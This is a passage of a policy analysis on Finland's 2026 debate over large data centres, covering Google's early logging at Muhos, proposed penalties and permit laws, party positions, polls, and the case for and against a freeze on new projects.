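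The government is also preparing investment support for power plants that can start quickly and run in any weather because, according to Multala, companies have built hardly any without support. In August the government had not said which kinds of energy would qualify. Gas plants would fit the description, and Greenpeace already objects to the prospect of gas plants next to data centres.

In August the government planned to present the grid bill later in the autumn. That leaves parliament little time, because government bills lapse at an election, as citizens' initiatives do. Parliament would have to finish work on the bill before the vote in April 2027 or leave the next government to start again.

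### Permits for foreign investors

The proposal closest to a national permit for data centres is a draft law on foreign investment, which is mainly about security. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment sent it out for comment in the summer, according to Uusitalo (2026), in *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*. At present a company needs building and environmental permits for a data centre, but no permit to set one up as a business. Under the draft, some foreign investors would need a permit to start new operations, such as data centres.

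The National Emergency Supply Agency, which maintains Finland's stockpiles and prepares for crises, would handle the first stage of an application, and the ministry would handle the second. An investor who went ahead without permission could have to pay a penalty.

Supo, the Finnish security police, supports the law and told the news agency STT in June that the law would help against risks connected with data centres in particular. Supo believes authoritarian states such as China and Russia have many reasons to want to own data centres in Finland. Whoever controls the building may be able to access the data in it or shut the data centre down.

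Business and technology associations fear that the draft would drive investors away. They object mainly to its definition of a foreign investor. The existing law treats investors differently depending on their country of origin, whereas the draft would require a permit for every investment within its scope, even one from another EU country. Sesterce, the French company planning an AI centre at Jämsä, might then face the same procedure as a company from outside Europe. The associations have a point here, because the risk Supo describes has little to do with France. But an investor from a hostile state could buy through an EU subsidiary, and a law that exempted EU companies would have to deal with that.

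The permit could also help municipalities. Saksi's interviewees said that confidentiality agreements and unknown owners left municipalities to deal with the uncertainty, and that secrecy sometimes limited what they could tell even their own elected members. Some wanted national guidance on judging whether a developer was reliable, and a state check on ownership would meet part of that need.

It would do almost nothing about forests or electricity bills, because an authority examining Google for security risks would consider ownership and data rather than the 330 hectares of forest at Muhos.

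### Penalties for starting before the assessment

*Demokraatti* reported in its headline on 9 October that Google would escape without sanctions, but Multala's statement concerned only the EIA law. On 15 October an environmental lawyer said that Google might also have broken the Building Act, which the company had cited to justify the early work. The lawyer said that this could lead to a penalty and that the felling could lead to reports to the police (Järvinen (2026), in *Google saattoi rikkoa myös rakentamislakia*). The police opened their investigation two weeks later.

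The EIA law still has a gap. The supervising authority can threaten a company with a fine to make it stop, but the threat covers only what the company does next. Google stopped when asked, so it paid nothing under that law for what it had already done.

The opposition wanted to close the gap at once. Eveliina Heinäluoma, a Social Democratic member of parliament, said that a study made afterwards would not bring back a felled forest, according to Demokraatti's *Googlen selviäminen hakkuista sanktioitta herätti opposition* (2026). Heinäluoma also argued that a system without penalties gives companies that break the rules a head start over those that wait for their assessments to finish.

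Centre Party leader Antti Kaikkonen proposed an administrative penalty for serious breaches of the EIA law. The authority would consider the gravity of the breach and the company's worldwide turnover. Kaikkonen said that Norway and Iceland already have administrative penalties for such breaches, and that in Denmark starting a project without permission can lead to a fine.

Basing fines on turnover would allow much larger penalties for a company of Google's size. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. A penalty of 0.1% of that would be roughly €345 million, about 400 times the €850,000 that has long been the maximum corporate fine in Finland. At the same rate, a small forestry company with a turnover of €5 million would pay €5,000. But a penalty introduced now could not normally apply to what Google did in 2026, because punishments are not supposed to be retroactive.

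Multala answered that parliament was already considering a bill to tighten the rules on breaches of environmental permitting. Heinäluoma asked whether the bill would also cover EIA duties. It may not, because an assessment is separate from a permit. A law about companies that ignore permits could miss a company that clears the land before applying for one, which was most of the problem at Muhos.

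Members of parliament from the Oulu district, which includes Muhos, were dismayed by Google's logging and demanded that the company pay full compensation (Laukka, 2026, *Kansanedustajat tyrmistyivät Googlen hakkuista*). It is not obvious who would receive the money for the trees, because Google had bought the land. Anyone downstream whose fishing or water had suffered would have a clearer claim.

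### How the measures compare with the demands

The marchers' five main demands go further than the government's plans, although the plans touch on three of them.

| Demand | Closest measure | Last reported stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on projects | None | – | Ministers want more investment |
| National coordination of permits | Grid priority rules | Bill promised for autumn 2026 | Covers only the grid connection |
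| | Permits for foreign investors | Draft sent out for comment, summer 2026 | Mainly concerned with security |
| Limit on the number of centres | None | – | Only the grid sets a practical limit |
| Substantial sanctions | Tighter rules on environmental permitting | In parliament, October 2026 | May not cover the EIA |
| Secure and affordable electricity | Grid priority rules | Bill promised for autumn 2026 | No limit on total demand |
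| | Support for new power plants | In preparation, August 2026 | Fuel and start date undecided |

The government has moved furthest on the demand for national coordination, though it started for its own reasons. But the new powers would be split. One body would look at the owner, grid companies would rank the applicants, the municipality would zone the land and the Licensing and Supervision Agency would deal with the environment. A project could satisfy all of them without anyone having decided whether Finland needed it.

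The higher electricity tax on data centres could also help lower other people's bills, but the government has not promised to use it that way.

### Where the parties stand

Saksi concludes from a review of the public debate that most parties accept data centres as part of the economy. They disagree on the conditions and on who should be responsible for electricity, the grid and the environment. The parties' statements since May support this.

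The Left Alliance has made the most far-reaching demands. The day after Google's announcement, its parliamentary group called for national steering and an approval procedure for new data centres, according to Demokraatti's *Vasemmistoliitosta varoitus* (2026). Timo Furuholm, the group's deputy chair, said that Orpo put a baffling amount of trust in the technology companies' assurances about electricity, and that without regulation there would not be enough power or grid capacity. An approval procedure would let the state refuse a project that met every existing legal requirement, which no authority can do now.

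On 13 October, the day after the protest at Google's office, the party's leader, Minja Koskela, called for a national strategy and strict limits. Data centres must benefit Finns, Koskela said, or there is no need for them. Demokraatti's *Vasemmistoliiton Koskela* (2026) lists what the party wants from operators:

- a separate data-centre tax
- long-term contracts to buy renewable electricity
- responsibility for balancing power, which covers demand when wind output falls
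- compensation for environmental damage
- use of the waste heat.

Minja Koskela also wants to ban data centres that mine cryptocurrency. Miners run computers around the clock to earn digital coins, and create few jobs for the electricity they use. But they can switch off within minutes when power is expensive, so they strain the grid less than most data centres. A ban would also not affect any of the AI centres that people were marching against.

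None of this amounts to a freeze. Hanna Sarkkinen, another Left Alliance member of parliament, said in a 2025 debate that data centres were welcome if they benefited society through taxes and waste heat (Eduskunta). The party has since become more demanding but hasn't reversed its position.

On 16 October, Left Alliance member of parliament Johannes Yrttiaho submitted a written question asking whether the government had prepared at all for a debt bubble in AI and data-centre companies to burst. He cited a warning from the International Monetary Fund that a collapse in those companies' shares could threaten the world's financial stability. Tiedonantaja's *Vasemmistoliiton Yrttiaholta välikysymys datakeskuksista* (2026) mistakenly calls the question an interpellation in its headline. An interpellation needs 20 members and ends in a vote of confidence in the government. Any member can submit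 a written question, and a minister answers it in writing.

The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, have focused on the law Google is suspected of breaking. Heinäluoma wanted the same rules for everyone, including the world's biggest technology companies. Männikkö, the district chairman who asked for a national estimate of costs and benefits, supports data centres in principle.

The Centre Party's interest began earlier and shows the influence of its rural voters. In a motion of 21 May, Kontu, Mehtälä and colleagues (2026) asked the government to develop incentives for valuable data centres and rules to steer them according to grid capacity, environmental effects, security and landowners' legal rights. The dispute over Harjulinja makes the concern for landowners easy to understand. The party wants data centres outside the big cities, and wants them to pay through Kaikkonen's penalties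 and a doubled electricity tax.

Among the Greens, Ohisalo is openly sceptical. Ohisalo's 18 November blog post criticising Stubb opens with the claims, attributed to an unnamed "they", that data centres are part of the green transition and that anyone who uses a phone must accept them. The post is a member's comment, not a party programme, so it is weak evidence of what the Greens would do in government.

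The governing coalition has disagreed most clearly over money. MTV Uutiset reported that the National Coalition worried about losing Google over the tax. The finance minister, Riikka Purra of the Finns Party, dropped the replacement support. She thought Finland was attractive enough without it, which does not amount to opposing data centres. The National Coalition remains the party keenest on investment, but Multala's grid rules show that it too accepts some steering.

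### Opinion polls and the 2027 election

In June a majority of Finns wanted the law to restrict the building of data centres, according to a poll for the farming newspaper Maaseudun Tulevaisuus. Tuominen (2026) reported in *MT-kysely* on 12 June that Left Alliance voters supported restrictions most strongly, and that people in the countryside viewed data centres more favourably than others did. The poll came three months before Google's announcement and the news from Muhos, so neither can explain the result.

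The November protests were mostly in large cities, which fits the difference between town and country. Rural people live closer to the sites but also stand to gain more of the jobs and tax revenue, and some may hope to sell land.

Majority support for restricting construction does not show that a majority wants a freeze, because restrictions could also include a legal duty to use waste heat, a limit on size or a ban near homes. In the poll for the energy company Helen, support was conditional on economic benefits for the area or use of the waste heat. Someone could agree with both polls by wanting a few useful data centres and strict rules for all of them.

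After the marches, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) wrote that Finns were turning against data centres. The signatures and crowds suggest that may be true, but the site did not cite a poll. A new poll repeating the June question would help show whether opinion had changed.

Saksi has suggested statements for the online questionnaires that many Finns use to compare candidates before an election. One is that Finland should restrict data centre construction even if this reduces investment. This is a better test than the usual polling questions because it includes a drawback. Another is that the state should decide nationally which projects get a grid connection, which would force candidates to take a position on a question Multala has left open.

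The issue is therefore likely to come up in the campaign for the April 2027 election, but it may not decide many votes. 凤凰网 reported that in the American midterm elections that same week in November, voters in several states backed local officials who had promised to stop or pause data centres. Finnish voters have less choice on whether to stop or pause them, since the main parties are offering different conditions for growth. The parties may differ most over the Left Alliance's approval procedure.

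### Should Finland freeze new projects?

More than 100 groups from 15 European countries joined the campaign to pause new large data centres until there are clearer rules. The best reason for a pause is that rules usually take effect too late to apply to the projects that prompted them.

Many of the planned data centres could get their zoning, permits and grid agreements while parliament debates the new laws. Stricter rules would then apply mainly to the remaining projects. Companies know the rules are coming, which gives them a reason to hurry. The most advanced projects are also served first, so companies that move faster are more likely to get power. There is no evidence that this is why Google cleared the land at Muhos so early. But the system rewards speed and barely punishes companies for starting too soon, so more land will probably be cleared early, and any forest lost would take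 a long time to grow back.

Uncertainty about AI is another reason to wait. If the bubble Yrttiaho describes burst in 2028, Finland could be left with cleared sites and with power lines that other customers have to pay for. A year's delay would give the government time to find out which projects have real customers. This argument is weaker for companies that have signed long contracts, and it assumes that officials would judge demand better than the people spending the money.

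Legal certainty is the most serious objection, but it carries less weight when a project is at an early stage. If the state stopped work on half-finished halls that had a building permit, it could expect demands for compensation, because the company had spent money relying on a lawful decision. A company that has only asked about a plot has no right to a zoning plan, and Pyhäjoki's municipal board turned down such a request in September under existing law.

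Grid connections are in between. Borenius argues that a customer's right of access to the grid is a core principle of electricity market law and that new rules should not undermine it. The firm has an interest because it advises companies on such projects, but the principle does exist in law. More than half of Saksi's interviewees said that the grid determines whether a project goes ahead. Freezing new connections for data centres would therefore be the most effective way to stop them, but also one of the easiest to challenge in court.

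Business groups add that uncertainty drives investors away. Borenius complained in August that vague political talk about regulation was harming the investment climate. Regulation must be predictable and long-term, according to Metsähallitus's summary of the national roadmap. Google's actions give this argument some support. It paused its Finnish expansion in November 2025 over the government's plan to raise the electricity tax (Kavanagh, 2025, *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax*), but announced its €13 billion investment after the tax had gone up.

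Google could accept the higher tax once it was settled. It had paused in response to a proposal, while the government was also discussing a replacement subsidy, and the pause may have been partly a bargaining move. Either way, a freeze "until regulation is in order" would create the uncertainty that companies say they dislike most, because nobody could tell when it would end. A freeze with a fixed end date would be easier to plan around.

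Some people use the same argument against strict enforcement, but it fails there because enforcing an existing law takes nothing from a company that planned to obey it. After Google's head in Finland seemed to suggest that Finns were making too much fuss about the law, the columnist Antti Leikas replied that supervision and critical debate are part of the stability that attracts investors (Leikas (2026), in *Suomi tarjoaa datakeskuksille sitä mitä ne haluavat*). His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the authorities were too hard on Google, but it doesn't justify a moratorium, which would change the rules for companies that had followed them.

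A freeze would also eliminate jobs in a building industry that is short of work, as Kimmo Palonen's column in Rakentaja-lehti implies. If the state let work continue on the 23 or more large centres already under construction, most of the job losses would come a year or two later, when those centres were finished and no new ones had started. Some of the lost projects would go to Sweden or Norway. Because the Nordic power markets are connected, Finns might then still pay part of the increase in electricity prices without getting the tax revenue.

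The Netherlands has tried a narrower version. In February 2022 its government stopped new permits for data centres that were both larger than 10 hectares and above 70 MW. The halt lasted nine months while the government wrote new rules, which confined such centres to a few places.

Something similar would suit Finland better than a general freeze. It could cover new zoning plans and grid agreements for the largest sites, last for a fixed period and exempt projects already under construction. That would protect the forests and grid capacity that companies have not yet claimed, and most of the objections about legal certainty would no longer apply. Several municipal leaders warned Saksi that sudden regulation damages the trust of companies and municipalities, so the government would need to announce the purpose and end date at the start.

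A national freeze would probably need its own law, which would be hard to pass in the few months parliament has left before the election. In that time it could perhaps pass the grid rules, or add a penalty for starting work before the assessment is complete. The penalty would be simpler, and both the Social Democrats and the Centre have already asked for it.
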